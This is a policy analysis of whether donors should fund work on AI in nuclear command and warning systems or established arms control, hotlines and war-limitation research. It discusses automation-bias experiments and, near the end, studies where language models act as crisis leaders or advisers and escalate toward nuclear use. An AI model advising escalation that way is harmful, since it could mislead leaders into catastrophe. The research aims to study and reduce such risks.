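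Singer also looks at what armed forces want AI for. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and they later raced to find hidden missiles and drones before Iran could fire them. AI helps with that kind of work, but it is less useful for nuclear plans, which mostly concern large targets chosen long in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence of China's general priorities, though a military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects in published tenders.

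On this view, Presidents Biden and Xi found it easy to affirm human control in 2024 because neither would have considered anything else. Singer thinks AI raises the risk of war in other ways, including through the arms race. A country with fewer warheads can still deter its rival, as China does with about 600 against the American 3,700. He doubts that leaders would tolerate a similar gap in AI, because many believe that whoever gets ahead could stay ahead permanently. Leaders also cannot count AI capability as they count ships or missiles, so they may misjudge a rival's strength or their own. Before 1914, European leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, but the war that followed was a stalemate for four years. Singer sees the same confidence in current claims that AI rewards the side that strikes first.

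The idea predates his article. In a World Economic Forum piece (2018), a researcher who co-wrote RAND's study of AI and nuclear war said that leaders who expect to lose if they hesitate may have "itchier trigger fingers", even though they remain in control.

Singer's last concern is speed. He argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, would leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. The example is weaker than it looks, at least for the United States, because its infrared satellites would detect the rocket that launches a glide weapon as they detect any other missile. Leaders would mainly have less time to confirm the attack by radar and work out where it was heading.

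The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 illustrates the problem better. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, one of which hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. They describe the missiles as having AI-based guidance, although the short distance would have caused the same problem without it. They also think the episode gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster. If they are right, Singer's worry about fast weapons is a reason to doubt that the launch decision is as safe as he thinks, because a leader with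 half a minute may have to leave much of the judgment to a machine.

History is another reason for doubt. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to other people in some circumstances, and the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed it to a crew in a bunker. A leader who fully trusts his own judgment can still plan for an attack that kills him before he can act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat the Soviet system as a precedent and doubt that every nuclear power would keep to a ban. They suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it might tempt states that feel highly vulnerable, and names North Korea and possibly Pakistan.

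A leader might want a machine because nobody could talk it out of retaliating. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel gains an advantage. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automating nuclear launch could give a similar advantage. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns NATO not to intervene. Some respondents read a vague threat, others an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and others one that an automated system would carry out. All three studies gave some evidence that automation made the threat more believable or effective, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public, unlike the politicians, also thought automation made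 an accidental launch more likely.

The experiment measured how a threatened country might react, not whether any leader would take the risk. Horowitz's later article suggests that most would not, because leaders usually want the freedom to control escalation. Singer is probably right about the United States and China, at least while both trust their forces to survive an attack. His argument is less convincing for a small nuclear power that fears losing its weapons in the first hour of a war.

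Donors who accepted Singer's argument would stop funding pledges against machine launch and studies that put a chatbot in charge of a simulated arsenal. Singer would redirect the effort to limiting hypersonic weapons, improving defences, and teaching political and military leaders what AI can do. But the funders' main claim is that people may approve a launch for bad reasons. Singer's reply that leaders would not follow a machine against their own judgment only partly answers this, because a president forms that judgment from a warning assessment and may not know which parts of it came from software.

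### The military case for better warning

Computers have filtered American missile warning data since the early radars, and by the 1970s, Hays recalls, satellites could automatically recognise the heat of a missile's exhaust. Supporters of AI see machine learning as a further step of the same kind. A system that could reliably tell sunlight from a rocket motor would have prevented the false alarm Petrov faced in 1983.

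They also expect benefits after the warning stage. Software could reroute messages around jamming and, after an attack, combine satellite, radar and signals intelligence to estimate which American forces had survived. A president who knew that the submarines were intact and could still receive orders would have less reason to rush to launch the silo missiles.

Horowitz adds that quicker detection could give officials more time to deliberate, and that software might avoid mistakes that tired, angry or badly trained people make. But by Blair's estimate, satellites already detect a launch about a minute after it happens, so faster detection would save less than a minute. Larger time savings would have to come from the assessment and briefing that follow, where there is less data to train software on and haste does more harm.

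Hays supports careful use of AI but warns that faster processing can bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report. He compares the danger to what happened in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. He recommends that designers put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.

Opponents of integration also fear that a military might trust the software enough to cut the number of watch officers, leaving no one like Petrov to question it. Horowitz replies that armed forces want systems that work, test them strictly and dislike losing control of their weapons. He still expects trust to be a problem, because people tend to rely on a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and learn how far to trust it only with experience. He presents this as a conceptual model and says there is too little evidence on AI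 and nuclear stability to support even a weak empirical claim.

### Why most alarms can still be false

When a detector looks for something extremely rare, most of its alarms will be false even if it is very accurate. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an example from the search for alien signals. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time examines a million signals, ten of them artificial. It will mistakenly flag about 1,000 natural signals, so only about 1% of the signals it flags are artificial.

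The same arithmetic applies to missile warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that satellites record 10,000 events a year that could be mistaken for an attack, such as fires, space launches and sunlight on clouds, and that a real attack comes once a century, so about one event in a million is an attack. Suppose the detector catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 1,000. Over a century it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and probably one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real would be about 0.1%.

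Suppose a machine-learning system catches just as many real attacks but raises a false alarm for only one harmless event in 100,000. Officers would then face one false alarm a decade instead of ten a year. That is a great improvement, because every false alarm is a chance for someone to make a fatal mistake. But there would still be about ten false alarms for each real attack, so any given alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real.

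A second sensor can help even more. Suppose a radar confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms one satellite false alarm in 1,000.

| Warning arrangement | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Older detector alone | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Better detector alone | 10 | 9% |
| Older detector, confirmed by independent radar | 1 | 50% |
| Better detector, confirmed by independent radar | 0.01 | 99% |
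| Better detector, confirmed by radar software that repeats half of its errors | 5 | 16% |

In this example, the older detector with an independent radar outperforms the better detector alone. Combining the better detector with the independent radar works best, but most of the gain disappears if the radar software makes the same mistakes as the satellite software, which might happen if engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks.

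Officers would also have to be careful with any confidence figure on the screen. If designers train a program on simulated data in which half the events are attacks, its "98%" is correct only where half of all events are attacks. If one event in a million were an attack, the same reading would mean about a one in 20,000 chance of an attack. Designers can correct for this only by choosing a figure for how likely an attack was before the alarm, which nobody knows.

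Leaders would rightly assume a higher chance of attack in a crisis than in peacetime. If they thought an attack was a thousand times more likely than usual, they would conclude that an alarm from the better detector alone was 99% likely to be real, instead of 9%. Their prior beliefs can therefore matter as much as the quality of the detector. An intelligence system that wrongly persuaded them war was close could make a false alarm convincing, even if the missile-warning software worked as designed.

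A donor persuaded by the military case would end grants for campaigns to keep machine learning out of early warning altogether. The money could instead go to testing whether two sensors fail independently and teaching officers to interpret probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's work on testing and certification already fits this view.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

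Deterrence depends on each side's belief that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Submarines hide at sea, and Russia and China also move missiles on trucks. AI could help an enemy find both without involving any nuclear command system.

Radar hardly works under water, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might make submarines easier to find. Software could combine faint clues from thousands of sensors, including sounds, small magnetic disturbances and wakes that satellite radar might pick up. Underwater drones could extend the search. Horowitz adds that a navy could place sensors at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and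 the United Kingdom, to detect submarines heading for the open ocean.

Machine learning is better suited to finding mobile missiles. Intelligence agencies collect more data than analysts can examine, and China's public parades of its launchers provide pictures for training. An attacker could fire nuclear weapons across the whole area where a launcher might be, so it would not need an exact position. Software that shrank this area would reduce the number of warheads needed.

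A state that feared losing its weapons in this way might use them early in a crisis. Its rival, expecting that, would have more reason to strike first, and the two could end up in a nuclear war neither wanted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which AI makes the ocean "transparent" and pinpoints every mobile launcher. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as such attacks become more feasible, every nuclear power will have to assume it is more likely to lose its forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) attributes the danger to one country's lead over another in AI capabilities.

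Carrying out such an attack would be much harder than finding a launcher in one photograph, because the attacker has to send the position to its forces and hit the launcher before it moves. According to a sample grant proposal on the Stanton Foundation's website, researchers have underrated gaps in satellite coverage, which can last tens of minutes. A launcher that drove for 20 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of up to about 1,250 square kilometres.

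The defender can also use cheap countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, decoy trucks, jamming and underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of submarines. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a navy can use the same new sensors to protect its missile submarines from vessels that hunt them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

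To disarm a state, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its nuclear forces at once. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 100 would be only 37%. It also could not rehearse the attack against the real targets. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome countermeasures, but they warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch.

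Governments and their advisers already take the possibility seriously. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which recommended road-mobile missiles partly because AI and other technology might expose US submarines. They also cite researchers at Tsinghua University who describe growing Chinese and Russian concern about mobile launchers being tracked. A worried state might build more silos or adopt launch on warning. Su and colleagues report American claims that China may be moving towards launch on warning, but do not show that AI is the reason.

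Donors who thought this the main danger could move money from NC3 to research on keeping nuclear forces hidden, or to talks about limiting efforts to track them. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) already studied the problem for the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Ending the NC3 grants altogether would be harder to justify, because a state that adopts launch on warning when it fears losing its missiles will depend more on its warning system. Horowitz also expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take greater risks with automation.

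### The systems that shape what leaders believe

Shanahan (2025) agrees in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that people must make the launch decision. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers automated launch a well-understood danger that governments could ban fairly easily. He worries more about the information leaders receive before they decide.

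In September 2025, he wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Strategic Command's later statements make that less certain. But he thought AI would almost certainly spread through the systems around NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors, intelligence tools and military networks feed into them or could. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading.

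Suppose an image-recognition program mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for missile launchers. An analyst then uses a language model to summarise the day's intelligence, and the summary includes launchers leaving their bases. A planning tool processes the summary and raises its estimate of the chance of war. The officer who briefs the president now has three reports that seem to agree, all based on one mistake. None of this software belongs to NC3, so a rule that covered only NC3 would not have prevented the error.

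Shanahan thinks language models may be a more immediate risk than people assume, because agencies already use them for work that seems unrelated to nuclear weapons. He expects errors to be harder to predict and contain with AI agents, which can act across several systems without a person directing each step. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants governments to map where AI could influence nuclear decisions and to have experts try to make those AI systems fail.

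RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a London defence institute, is more hopeful about AI-assisted analysis. It argues that critics overlook how much such analysis resembles existing intelligence work, and that AI will matter most by helping people think differently about escalation and risk. Intelligence agencies passed on errors long before they had AI, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may differ little from earlier ones. But AI may make errors harder to trace. Two analysts who copied the same faulty report could discover this by comparing their sources, whereas two who relied on the same model might cite different sources and still repeat its mistake.

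Shanahan's argument would also give funders much more to cover, because almost any military software could influence what a president believes. Chaudhry and Klein's call for strict auditing of military AI in general would widen their work in a similar way. Mapping all the relevant software would require secret information that most grant recipients do not have, and Shanahan says no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Of his proposals, the disclosure rule looks best suited to a modest grant, because an outside group could draft one and test it in an unclassified exercise.

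## The view that established nuclear work should come first

A donor can accept every warning about AI in nuclear command and still think the next grant should go to established nuclear work. Arms control, crisis hotlines and unofficial talks between rivals could help in many kinds of nuclear crisis, whether or not software played a part, and many good proposals for such work go unfunded. Longview Philanthropy reports that the first round of grants from the consortium it helped to found covered about 8% of the total value of proposals that looked promising. The end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, in February 2026, has made the older work more urgent.

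### What the established work does

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed them to inspect each other's bases. A state that knows roughly what its rival has is less likely to feel pressure to build more weapons or to fear a surprise attack, and smaller arsenals would do less damage however a war began. But arms control can't correct a false alarm, and 1,550 warheads a side would still be enough for a catastrophe. New START had also lost much of its value as a source of information by 2023, when Russia stopped taking part in its data exchanges.

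A successor to New START looks distant. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months but find little agreement on what a new treaty might contain. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the old limits while the two sides negotiated. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should already have begun, because they would need long and meticulous work by experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

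On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept a cap while its arsenal remains much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals, as AP reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

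Donors can pay people to work out the terms of a treaty before governments negotiate it. The Arms Control Association wants the three countries, as well as Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A grant could fund an inspection plan for such a freeze, though the plan would go unused until the governments wanted it.

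Crisis channels let leaders ask each other what is happening before they act on a guess. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and other rivals have set up their own. Governments have sometimes shut these lines off or left calls unanswered. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an encrypted network that would link the leaders of every nuclear-armed state and keep working when other communications failed, such as CATALINK, a proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology. A hotline is useful whether a crisis began with a border clash, a coup or a computer error, but only if someone answers and the caller believes what they say.

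Track 2 dialogue brings together people outside government from rival states, such as scholars and retired officers, and Track 1.5 talks add some serving officials. Longview funds both kinds to keep communication open when official diplomacy has frozen. Founders Pledge looks for participants who have held office or are likely to hold it later. Participants can explore ideas without committing their governments, and they learn more about how the other side thinks, which could help in any later dispute between the same states. But they cannot make their governments act, and it is hard to show afterwards that a policy came from the talks.

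Work to limit a nuclear war starts from the assumption that prevention has failed. For example, researchers ask how two governments could stop after one side had exploded a single weapon over the sea as a warning, which targets, if hit, would make stopping impossible, and how either side could offer terms. Rodriguez, interviewing Ruhl for 80,000 Hours, asked how states could de-escalate after a nuclear war had knocked out their usual communications with each other. Because this work concerns what happens after the first explosion, it applies to any nuclear war, however it began.

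Research on the effects of nuclear war is mostly about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests. Donors have paid Rutgers University to model the climate and its consequences for people, and Penn State University to study foods that could be produced in such conditions. The results could help governments store food and plan emergency production, and might make leaders more cautious. Like war limitation, this research covers large wars from any cause, but it mainly reduces deaths after a war and does much less to prevent one. Two groups of modellers have rebutted each other's work for years over how severe the cooling would be, and Ruhl calls the science "shoddy". Donors therefore have reason to doubt any single forecast of famine and to fund better models.

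### The right-of-boom argument

Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* argues that donors should give priority to limiting and surviving nuclear wars. It divides nuclear work at "boom", the moment of first use. Disarmament, non-proliferation and most arms control fall to the left of boom. Managing escalation, ending the war, civil defence, food supplies and missile defence fall to the right. Hotlines count mainly as right-of-boom work, though they can also help earlier.

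The argument begins with the difference in scale between nuclear disasters. If a terrorist bomb killed 100,000 people and an all-out war killed a billion, preventing the war would be worth 10,000 times as much, all else equal. Donors should therefore care most about preventing the largest wars. But there has been too little experience of nuclear war to test which interventions would do that. Founders Pledge recalls that the Pentagon official Alain Enthoven reportedly said "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have" to a general who questioned his lack of military experience.

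Founders Pledge suggests that donors who cannot rank interventions by results look for neglected ones. It searched a database of peace and security grants and estimated that right-of-boom work received at most one-thirtieth of the money in the nuclear field. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thought even that was too high. He suggested that the neglect is political, because people on the left worry that controlling a nuclear war would become an argument for new weapons, while people on the right worry about looking like Dr Strangelove. If he is right, donors have avoided the subject for reasons largely unrelated to how much good a grant would do.

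Founders Pledge combines these points in a principle it calls robust diversification, which it borrowed from its own work on climate change. It has two parts:

1. A donor who is deeply uncertain should combine strategies that are likely to fail in different circumstances. If nuclear war turns out to be very hard to prevent but fairly easy to stop, a portfolio made up only of prevention would do badly, and one that included war limitation would do better.
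2. A donor should favour strategies that still work if pessimistic assumptions prove correct, because the worst outcomes account for so much of the expected harm. For nuclear weapons, that means work that helps after deterrence has failed.

A thirtyfold gap in funding does not necessarily make a grant thirty times as effective. Suppose that each doubling of spending on either prevention or war limitation reduced expected harm by the same amount. With $29 going to prevention for every $1 going to war limitation, an extra dollar would achieve 29 times as much in war limitation. If doubling the war limitation budget reduced harm by only a tenth as much as doubling the prevention budget, an extra dollar would achieve about three times as much in war limitation. Founders Pledge makes its claim "all else equal" and acknowledges that the tractability of escalation control is crucial.

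There are good reasons to think that all else is not equal. Once a nuclear war has begun, a few frightened people will make the decisions, and a think tank's report may not reach them. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* also objected that past spending is the wrong measure, because governments would spend heavily on limiting a war as soon as one started, but conceded that some thinking cannot be rushed. The concession seems more important than the objection, since a war might last only hours.

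Planning for limited war may also make it more tempting. Founders Pledge replies that accidents happen whether or not anyone has planned for them, and that civil defence could even discourage an attacker by making the effect of its weapons harder to predict. But it also quotes research that found Chinese experts doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started, and that this belief restrains China's leaders from even limited use. A dialogue that persuaded them otherwise might remove that restraint.

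*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives the argument some independent support. In workshops, 36 forecasters and subject specialists considered imaginary crises between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate through a series of thresholds, including a nuclear alert, first use in the region and an attack on an American state.

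Work on any step in such a chain can reduce the overall risk. If a crisis has a 40% chance of leading to an alert, an alert has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use, and nuclear use has a 50% chance of leading to all-out war, the overall chance is 2%. Halving any one of these invented figures halves the overall chance. The study concluded that discouraging nuclear alerts and reducing the pressure to escalate after first use were neglected and could matter a great deal.

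However, its numbers deserve little weight because the estimates varied widely, as the study itself emphasizes. It cites eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated the danger to London in March 2022. Their highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

### Why Founders Pledge also backs work on AI

Founders Pledge made this argument after publishing its report on military AI. Ruhl's guide lists machine learning among the changes that could upset deterrence, along with China's growing arsenal and a shortage of money after the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the field. But none of the three examples of promising nuclear grants in the guide's summary is about AI. They are for research on deterrence among three large nuclear powers, right-of-boom analysis, and studies that challenge conventional wisdom.

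The two positions are compatible because the AI report identifies a way the risk of war might grow, while the right-of-boom argument is about where an extra dollar would do the most good when nobody knows which risk will matter. A diversified portfolio can include both. Founders Pledge now describes backchannel diplomacy, confidence-building measures for military AI and nuclear risk reduction as parts of the same programme.

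The two subjects also overlap. After a first strike, leaders would depend on damaged command systems to learn what had happened and to order their forces to stop. Software that misjudged the damage could turn a limited war into an all-out one. When Founders Pledge made its one-in-thirty estimate, it counted a 2017 grant for an international code of conduct on nuclear command, control and communications as right-of-boom work. A donor who takes the right-of-boom argument seriously could therefore fund research on AI in NC3, provided the research covered what happens after the first explosion as well as false alarms before it.

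### What forecasters thought would help

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study is the most direct attempt to compare the options. Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear specialists, most of whom worked at universities and think tanks, and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median specialist answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the specialists' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%.

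In a second survey, in the summer of 2024, participants estimated how much various policies would change that risk. They had to consider only each policy's own effects, and ignore that a new agreement might be a sign of better relations. They also estimated each policy's chance of adoption, with and without $500 million for a non-profit group working to bring it about. Everyone answered questions on six general policies.

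| Policy | Reduction in risk: specialists | Reduction in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million: specialists | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Fail-safe reviews by all nuclear-armed states | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
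| Joint assessment of AI in NC3 and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| Treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |

In a fail-safe review, a government searches its own systems for ways a false alarm, a malfunction or a human error could lead to nuclear use, and plans how to prevent it. The AI policy would require the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to agree on how to assess AI in NC3, and then suspend the uses they judged most dangerous.

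The six policies included an agreement on AI in NC3. Specialists thought it would reduce risk as much as fail-safe reviews and was more likely to happen than any of the other five policies. Superforecasters viewed it less favorably. When participants ranked policies for funding, 52% of specialists put the AI agreement in their top three, compared with 70% for the crisis network and 61% for fail-safe reviews. The results support putting a crisis network first, but not treating AI in NC3 as a distraction.

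Smaller groups considered policies for particular rivalries. The median specialist in a group of 25 thought a successor to New START would cut the risk by 20%, but that $500 million would raise its chance of adoption only from 20% to 25%. Ten specialists estimated that regular high-level nuclear talks between the United States and China would cut the risk by 25% and had a 45% chance of happening, or 55% with the money. Those talks would be official, so the figures are weak evidence about Track 2. The median participant in the first survey thought a summit between rivals would not change the risk, which is a reason not to expect much from Shenzhen unless detailed talks follow.

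Multiplying each policy's reduction in risk by the extra chance of adoption gives a crude estimate of what the $500 million might achieve. Using the specialists' medians, the money would cut the overall risk by about 3% if spent on fail-safe reviews, 2.5% on the crisis network, 2% on the AI agreement and 1% on a successor to New START. Using the superforecasters' medians, the cut would be 1.2% for the crisis network, 0.3% for fail-safe reviews and 0.2% for the AI agreement. Multiplying medians in this way is not strictly valid, and Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. The specialists' figures for the three leading policies are nonetheless too close to show which should come first, while the superforecasters clearly favoured the crisis network.

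The two groups may have differed partly because they disagreed about how a nuclear war would start. Specialists gave a 1.3% chance that some state would use nuclear weapons by 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack, and a 1% chance of deliberate use. Superforecasters put mistaken use at 0.1% and deliberate use at 0.5%. A donor who agrees with the superforecasters has less reason to fund better warning software, since most of the danger would come from leaders who understood the situation and chose to fire.

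The study has gaps that matter for this comparison. Few participants came from Eastern Europe or East Asia, and none of the six general policies was solely about limiting a war or surviving it. The AI policy was an agreement among governments, so the survey did not measure the value of the testing, training and research that most AI grants pay for. The forecasts were also made before New START expired and before Strategic Command's recent statements about AI. A later article based on the same two surveys, presented in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* seminar, reports the same 5% and 1% figures and again ranks crisis communication first.

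### Whether general measures would catch an AI failure

The main argument for established work is that it does not require anyone to predict the cause of the next crisis. Suppose faulty software leads American analysts to believe that Chinese missile launchers are leaving their garrisons to prepare for an attack. The president could call Beijing, and Chinese officials could explain the movement and invite the Americans to check their explanation against later satellite images. Two days of exchanges might end the crisis even if neither government discovered that software had caused it. A grant for AI in NC3 would have helped only if the research it funded had found that fault.

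A hotline would help much less if the software reported missiles already in flight and leaders had only minutes to decide. Even if Beijing answered at once and denied launching anything, the denial would prove little, because a government that had attacked might also deny it. Only an independent sensor could confirm whether missiles had been launched. General measures are therefore best at catching mistakes that develop over hours or days, and they do little about the most dangerous kind of software failure.

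Fail-safe reviews, which are meant to find such faults before a crisis, could deal with that failure. Some participants in the forecasting study thought worries about AI might persuade governments to carry out the reviews. For this policy, funders mostly don't have to choose between established work and AI work, because reviewers would need the testing methods and technical training that some of the AI grants pay for.

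Supporters of the AI work also argue that talks about AI might be possible even though arms control talks are not, because China has shown little interest in limiting its warheads but has affirmed human control over nuclear use. The Shenzhen declaration weakens that argument a little, because China has now also promised to discuss nuclear risks in general. If that promise leads to talks with a date and an agenda, donors who prefer established work will have a much better opportunity than they had when New START expired.

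## Whether AI advice makes escalation more likely

The grantmakers' central premise is that AI can cause escalation even if a person approves every launch. The risk depends on how often the software gives bad advice and how often people follow it, and researchers have mostly studied the two separately. In some experiments, researchers measure how often people doing a task follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. In others, language models act as leaders or advisers in invented crises. Only one of the experiments described here, a small one, had people decide whether to use nuclear weapons with a machine's advice.

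### People who take advice from a machine

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested how people identify aircraft and did not involve nuclear weapons. The researchers showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and asked whether each plane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the opinion was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

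People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with a middling background in AI switched most often after AI advice, at an estimated rate of 25%, compared with 20% among those with the least background and 16% among those with the most. When the adviser was said to have been extensively tested, participants switched more often for the human analyst than for the algorithm.

These rates do not measure automation bias directly, because a decision aid is meant to help people correct wrong answers. The participants were also ordinary adults with nothing at stake.

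In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) dealt with some of these problems. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To isolate automation bias, they counted those who switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

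They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds, almost the same as the public's 45%. The 44% figure looks inflated. It is a share of 516 rounds, roughly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's own judgment and there was nothing to reject. The same total explains why the paper's simpler comparison gives lower rates of automation bias, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public.

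The cadets' result is encouraging, but they were about 22 years old and had not yet served as officers. They volunteered in return for a little course credit, and the public had taken the test three years before them. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but cannot prove it. The design also could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert.

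The cadets' judgment might help less in a warning centre than it did here. They switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-placed trust, which it usually would be, but a military would give its strongest assurances about any AI in a nuclear warning system. Rautenbach worried about a rare failure in a system with an excellent record, and such a failure would mislead people who trust well-tested systems. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

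Distrusting a system can be just as dangerous as trusting it too much. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian plane as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that identification.

An undergraduate thesis came much closer to the nuclear case by putting 113 people in a position like Petrov's. In each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea was about to launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, though the experimenter had written it.

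In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI. A third group had seen the AI fail badly in an earlier crisis, and 9.1% of them launched.

The effect is large, but the groups were small. The percentages fit 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the main result rests on about eight extra launches. No group had a human adviser, and people might have followed a confident analyst just as readily. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. They were also choosing whether to start a nuclear war, whereas Petrov only had to decide what to report.

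The third group's result may be the most useful, because it suggests that letting operators see the system fail during training is an inexpensive remedy. But the thesis tested this only on a false alarm, so it cannot show whether the same people would also have dismissed a real one.

Slovic and Lin (2026) also warn, in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, that AI could give leaders more information than they can absorb in a crisis. None of these experiments tested that, since the aircraft studies gave people one recommendation at a time and the thesis gave them a single page of indicators.

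### Language models in simulated crises

Four experiments with language models matter most here. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight invented countries (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national security experts in the same crisis (*Human vs. Machine*, 2024). Payne set models against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked models to recommend a course of action to a state (*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). The main figures from these experiments differ greatly, partly because the researchers counted different things.

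| Experiment | Models | What counted as nuclear use | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
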